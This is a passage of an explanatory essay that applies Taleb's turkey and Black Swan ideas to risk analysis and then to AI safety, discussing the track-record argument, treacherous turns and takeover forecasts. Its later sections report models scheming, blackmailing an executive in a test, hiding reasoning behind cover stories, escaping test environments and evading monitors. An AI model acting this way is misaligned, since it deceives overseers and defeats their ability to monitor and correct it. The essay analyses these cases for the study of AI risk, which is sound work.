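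The report by the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates these distinctions with a man called John. He drinks every day from a container that normally holds water, and one day the liquid in it is poisonous. Risk analysts who had never heard of this poison could have learned about it from other specialists. If they had listed the poison but ruled it out by a physical argument, someone would have needed to check whether the argument's assumptions held for that container.

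The report also recommends stating how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. Most people would give heads a 50% chance both for an ordinary coin and for an unseen coin that might be bent, but they know much more about the ordinary one. This advice would have helped the turkey, whose 99.9% confidence in breakfast rested on much weaker knowledge than the butcher's 99% confidence in the slaughter.

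Writers disagree about whether an event that somebody has thought of can be a Black Swan. In *NASSIM TALEB*, Udland (2014) mocks the bank Société Générale for publishing a quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks, arguing that acknowledging a possibility disqualifies it. Santoli and Siebenbrunner also define a Black Swan as an event that a given observer cannot imagine. Aven's definition is broader and fits Taleb's example better. Taleb calls a $5 million loss a Black Swan for the statistician with the bell curve, even though the statistician can imagine the loss and calculates its probability, which is so small that he ignores it.

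Santoli and Siebenbrunner then prove that unimaginable events must occur. They assume that some event occurs which is so bad that the observer can imagine nothing worse, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. It follows that an event the observer can't imagine occurs. The proof is valid, but the second assumption implies an endless series of ever worse disasters, and a sceptic has little reason to grant it.

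### Misjudging a world that does not change

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that Black Swans, which people often blame on a changing world, can also arise in an unchanging one if people misjudge it. Their machine-learning paper, *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, gives the example of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. They argue that the bank's capacity to bear losses stayed the same during its last 72 hours, and that only investors' perception of it changed.

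Their formal definition concerns an agent that chooses actions in various situations and receives a payoff each time. The odds and payoffs never change, but the agent sees both through a distortion. A combination of a situation and an action is a Black Swan if it meets two conditions:

1. **High risk.** The true payoff R is much worse than the perceived payoff u(R), so that R − u(R) < −C for some large number C.
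2. **Rarity.** The true probability is above zero but below some small number ε, and the agent perceives it as zero.

One of their theorems shows that, with enough experience, the agent's estimates converge on the values of the world as it perceives it. But under certain conditions, the theorem also shows, the gap between the perceived world and the real one stays above a fixed minimum, no matter how long the agent keeps learning. More data can't correct the error if the same distortion affects all of it.

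The definition is narrower than the paper's general argument. People don't always dismiss rare losses. In the paper's example, most would pay $15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is only $10. The definition also requires knowing the true odds, which only an outsider with perfect information could supply, so it is useful for proving theorems but hard to apply to an actual bank.

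Taleb's turkey does not meet the definition either, because its slaughter was almost certain under the true odds. It is also unclear whether the turkey's world changed. To the turkey, the rules changed on day 1,001, but the butcher had followed the same plan all along.

### Anyone can claim to have been the butcher

Vermeulen accuses Taleb of claiming in hindsight that he saw Covid-19 coming. Taleb refused to call the pandemic a Black Swan because it was "wholly predictable", but one of his own marks of a Black Swan is that it looks predictable afterwards. Vermeulen compares this to "heads I win, tails you lose", since looking predictable can count either for or against the label. Taleb pointed to a paper he had co-written in January 2020, but Vermeulen likens this to watching a tsunami through binoculars after the earthquake, because almost two months had passed since the first reported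 case.

Some of these arguments arise because people mean different events. Vermeulen notes that an outbreak of a new virus was fairly predictable, while a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 was much less so. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 raises the same difficulty. GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* includes it among disasters that followed largely unheeded warnings. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association agrees that a risk analysis should obviously include a blowout, but considers this one a black swan because of the unforeseen combination of failures behind it. For example, the crew misjudged pressure tests, and a valve that should have sealed the well did not.

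The reasoning is no longer circular if people judge predictability by what somebody wrote down beforehand. Taleb does better by this test on the financial crisis than on Covid-19. In *The Black Swan*, which he wrote between 2003 and 2006, he warned that banks were merging into a few very large, interrelated institutions. In 2006, he also wrote that the mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite". The American government took control of it two years later.

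A record of successful warnings is still not enough, because someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. Measuring surprise can account for this if forecasters state probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a crash a 99% chance every year, another gives it 10%, and it comes in the tenth year. The first forecaster has almost no surprise in that year but 6.6 bits in each of the nine quiet years, for a total of about 60. The second has a total of about 5. Taleb's remark about Fannie Mae gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score it this way. *Mastering Uncertainty* reports advance warnings of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares, but a fair score would also have to count any warnings that were not followed by a crash.

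## The turkey in arguments about AI surprise and warning signs

Writers who worry about artificial intelligence use Taleb's turkey to argue against forecasts that rely on past experience. Many people expect humanity to cope with AI because it coped with earlier automation. The turkey also had a reassuring past, until the butcher killed it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. Some writers add that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, may itself be a Black Swan. It would be one mainly for people who don't take the possibility seriously, because those who do are already partly protected from the surprise.

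*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about observers with a stock market crash instead of a turkey. It separates known unknowns, dangers people have identified but only partly understand, from unknown unknowns, which they have not identified. It describes the crash of 1987 as a known unknown to "a prescient few" and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else.

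A commenter called barishnamazov on the technology forum Hacker News casts the AI itself as the turkey. In the commenter's example, a coding assistant writes perfect code for a thousand days because its tasks resemble its training data. On day 1,001 somebody asks for something slightly unusual, and the assistant's code deletes the company's database. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the self-driving cars of 2021. Despite enormous amounts of training data, the cars could still fail in rare road scenes, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt or a traffic officer holding one upside down. It is fair to treat the AI as the turkey, but the larger dispute is about whether people are.

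### The track-record argument

The track-record argument infers that AI is safe because it has caused no catastrophe so far. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have used AI widely for years, and it has caused no catastrophe.
2. Future AI systems will resemble past ones in whatever matters for safety.
3. Therefore, future AI systems will probably not cause a catastrophe.

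People seldom state the premise about resemblance. For example, a commenter on *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on the record of technology in general. The commenter has seen no good argument for expecting catastrophe when businesses face their usual incentives, and asks why AI should be an exception.

People who give the turkey reply argue that AI's record may be a poor guide to the next system, just as the turkey's feedings were a poor guide to the thousand and first day. But we also have only a past record for lifts, refrigerators and aeroplanes. If the mere possibility of a break were enough to dismiss a good record, it would count against every safe technology. This is Hume's doubt about induction again, and it is no more reason to fear AI than to fear a refrigerator. The reply needs a specific reason to expect a break, such as the turkey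 would have if it learned what happened to last year's flock.

One such reason is that AI keeps becoming more capable. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who tries an experimental drug against his doctor's advice. He takes 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and laughs at the doctor's warnings each time he turns out fine. Then he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The smaller doses were safe, but that was little evidence about whether the larger one would be.

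The comparison assumes that AI has a toxic dose, meaning a level of capability at which it causes harm. Alexander defends this assumption by arguing that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model Meta was developing has already hacked another organisation's system during testing. This is still far from a catastrophe, and a sceptic can accept that AI has a toxic dose while doubting that the harm would ever be catastrophic.

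Alexander also works out how much people should discount warnings that have failed before. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new step carries a 2% chance of disaster and that there is no danger at all. Three safe steps lower the probability of the 2% theory only from 50% to 48.5%, and it takes about 34 safe steps to halve its odds. If the theory were instead that each step carries a 90% chance of disaster, three safe steps would cut its odds by a factor of 1,000. A safe record therefore discredits people who were sure of disaster much faster than people who warned of a small risk.

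Engineers trust aeroplanes both for their record and because they understand why they stay up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a similar approach to AI. Developers would produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This concession comes close to denying that future systems will resemble past ones, even though OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in believing that they will.

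### Behaving well while people watch

The other main reason to expect a break is that a dangerous system might also behave well for a time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with aims that its makers would reject may cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It acts on those aims only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom imagines driverless cars crashing less often as they get smarter over the years, which leads people to conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then go boldly "into the whirling knives". Bostrom doesn't mention a turkey in this passage, but like the turkey, these people are most confident just before the break.

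In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considered systems that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. His subjective estimate was about a 25% chance that standard methods would produce such a system, given AI sophisticated enough to scheme.

If such systems are possible, a good record is evidence against carelessness but not against scheming. Suppose engineers give a new model a 90% chance of being trustworthy, a 9% chance of being careless (misbehaving on one task in a hundred), and a 1% chance of being a schemer that never misbehaves under observation. The model then completes 1,000 supervised tasks without a fault. A careless model would do this about once in 23,000 attempts, so the engineers can practically rule carelessness out. A schemer would be certain to do it, so the probability that the model is a schemer rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

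This result assumes that the schemer never slips. If it slips on one task in a thousand, the same clean record lowers the probability that the system is a schemer to 0.4%. A long record of good behaviour is therefore useless as evidence against scheming only if a schemer would never slip. The practical question is how well AI systems can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and how much their behaviour differs between the two.

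Evading a monitor does not require superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever researchers were monitoring them. They also mention Volkswagen, which built cars to cheat emissions tests. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, where the cars' software did not detect a test.

Language models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found that a model's behaviour also differed depending on whether it said it was being tested. Researchers placed the company's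 Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional firm that planned to replace it, and gave it the means to blackmail an executive. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had written that it was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by the model's own statements, so the comparison does not prove that recognising a test caused the restraint, but it suggests that a good test score can overstate how well a model would behave elsewhere.

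More recent evidence is less precise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed sources who said some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

All this weakens the track-record argument, but it also counts against the idea of a flawless deceiver, because people caught these models. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts an example from a lecture by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code, tried to hide what it had done, and created a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer. A schemer this clumsy would not get through many thousands of tasks unnoticed,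 but we can't tell from the record whether later ones will be less clumsy.

### Who would the butcher be?

The AI companies are the obvious candidates for the butcher's role, because they know more about their systems than the public does. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some think the companies should stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and may overrepresent worried staff, but neither company dismissed the concern when it replied. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

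Outsiders can miss events that have already affected them. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which models had got out of the test environment. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Public progress can also be hard to judge. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares recent advances to racing cars. An engineer knows that 400 miles an hour is remarkable and 150 is common, but both are a blur to a spectator at the trackside. The comparison doesn't mention the turkey, but the spectator has a similar problem.

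Two American states have passed laws that make AI companies share some of what they know. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Like the news of last year's flock, an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, but it may help people avoid something worse. SB 53 also requires summaries of the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. That protection matters because so much of the public's information comes from anonymous staff.

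But no law can make a company report a danger it has not noticed, and developers are often surprised by their own work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, gives two earlier examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose cases where the expert was too pessimistic about progress, and he acknowledges that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. He argues that the work looked much the same to the experts whether success was near or far off, until very near the end.

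Events in 2026 support him on this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers at both companies. A developer in this position knows more than the public but much less than a butcher, who has decided what will happen and when.

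An AI in the butcher's role is hypothetical. Taleb tells his readers about the slaughter, but nobody knows whether any AI system has a hidden plan or ever will have one. Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that involves no deceit. An AI with the goal of making its sponsors happy might be helpful for years, until it becomes clever enough to discover that electrodes in their brains would work better. Before that discovery, nobody would be in the butcher's position, because neither the people nor the AI would expect the change.

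### Smoke under the door

The analogy is weakest on warning signs, meaning observations that are more likely if an event is coming than if it is not. Taleb's turkey had no warning signs, but people have had several about AI, most of them public. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted training in August after models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September because an agent had evaded its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

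In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reports. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" and an individual trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the figure he gave in an interview a week later. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but said he spoke as a private citizen. In the interview, published as *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

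An AI takeover in the next year would not be a Black Swan for Christiano. At a probability of 10%, it would carry 3.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than flipping three heads in a row. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would be even less surprised, because in *The Problem* they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They also write that AI's pace has caught governments and voters "flat-footed". A takeover would be a Black Swan for a minister who had never heard these warnings and, on Aven's definition, also for one who had heard them but judged the danger negligible.

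A pause in training is an ambiguous sign, however. In the September incident, an AI agent got past a barrier, but 北京商报 also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. Readers will disagree about whether the company is losing control of its models or its safeguards are working. Yudkowsky expected this kind of disagreement. He compared warning signs to smoke under a door, where people will always be able to argue about whether it means fire.

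Yudkowsky takes the image of a fire alarm from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, yet people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that no event before AGI itself would have this effect. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed many of the proposed tests, such as beating people at Go and passing the Turing test, without any general agreement that AGI was near.

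Events since 2017 do not entirely support his view. OpenAI halted its training twice in 2026, and American lawmakers responded to that summer's incidents by pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, so people evidently can act on disputed warning signs. The students in the experiment are also a better model of this situation than the turkey, which lacked information. They could already see the smoke, and seeing one person stand up to leave would have helped them more than further information about it.

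Warning signs may be poor guides to timing even when people accept them. A reader replying to *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* compares the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs arrive like this, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get no warning that one is near.

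Developers can also destroy a warning sign by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people monitor it for evidence of cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it much improved. Fortune reports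 that OpenAI knows of this danger and designs its training to reduce it.

### Is a forecast the same as the butcher's knowledge?

Sceptics of AI catastrophe can accept nearly all of this and still reject the comparison. The butcher expects the slaughter because he has seen many Thanksgivings, has this year's orders and holds the knife. Christiano has no earlier takeovers to count, and the mechanism he fears has never run to completion. Expert estimates also vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within twenty years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. The two figures may cover different periods, but a butcher could be far more precise about the turkey's chances. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe may be well informed, as the butcher is, or may only be anxious.

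Sceptics also have a reason to expect continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. Slow adoption would give people time to discover failures while these are still small, as they did with earlier technologies. This is a better argument than the track record alone because it gives a reason for the record to continue. It is less reassuring about models inside the companies that build them, where OpenAI found its new kinds of failure before any customer had adopted the models.

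The objection about knowledge is strongest against people who are sure of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% already admits a great deal of ignorance, and a sceptic who prefers 0.1% can't justify the lower number by ignorance alone and needs evidence for it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the inference from "nobody can predict what AI will do" to "it will be fine". Inferring "it will be a disaster" from the same premise is no better, and people who use the turkey to argue that the past teaches nothing sometimes come close to doing so.

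Waiting will not settle the disagreement quickly. Someone who thought the 10% and 0.1% estimates equally credible would still give the higher one a 47% probability after a year without a takeover. If both sides repeated their forecasts every year, that probability would fall to 26% after ten years without one.
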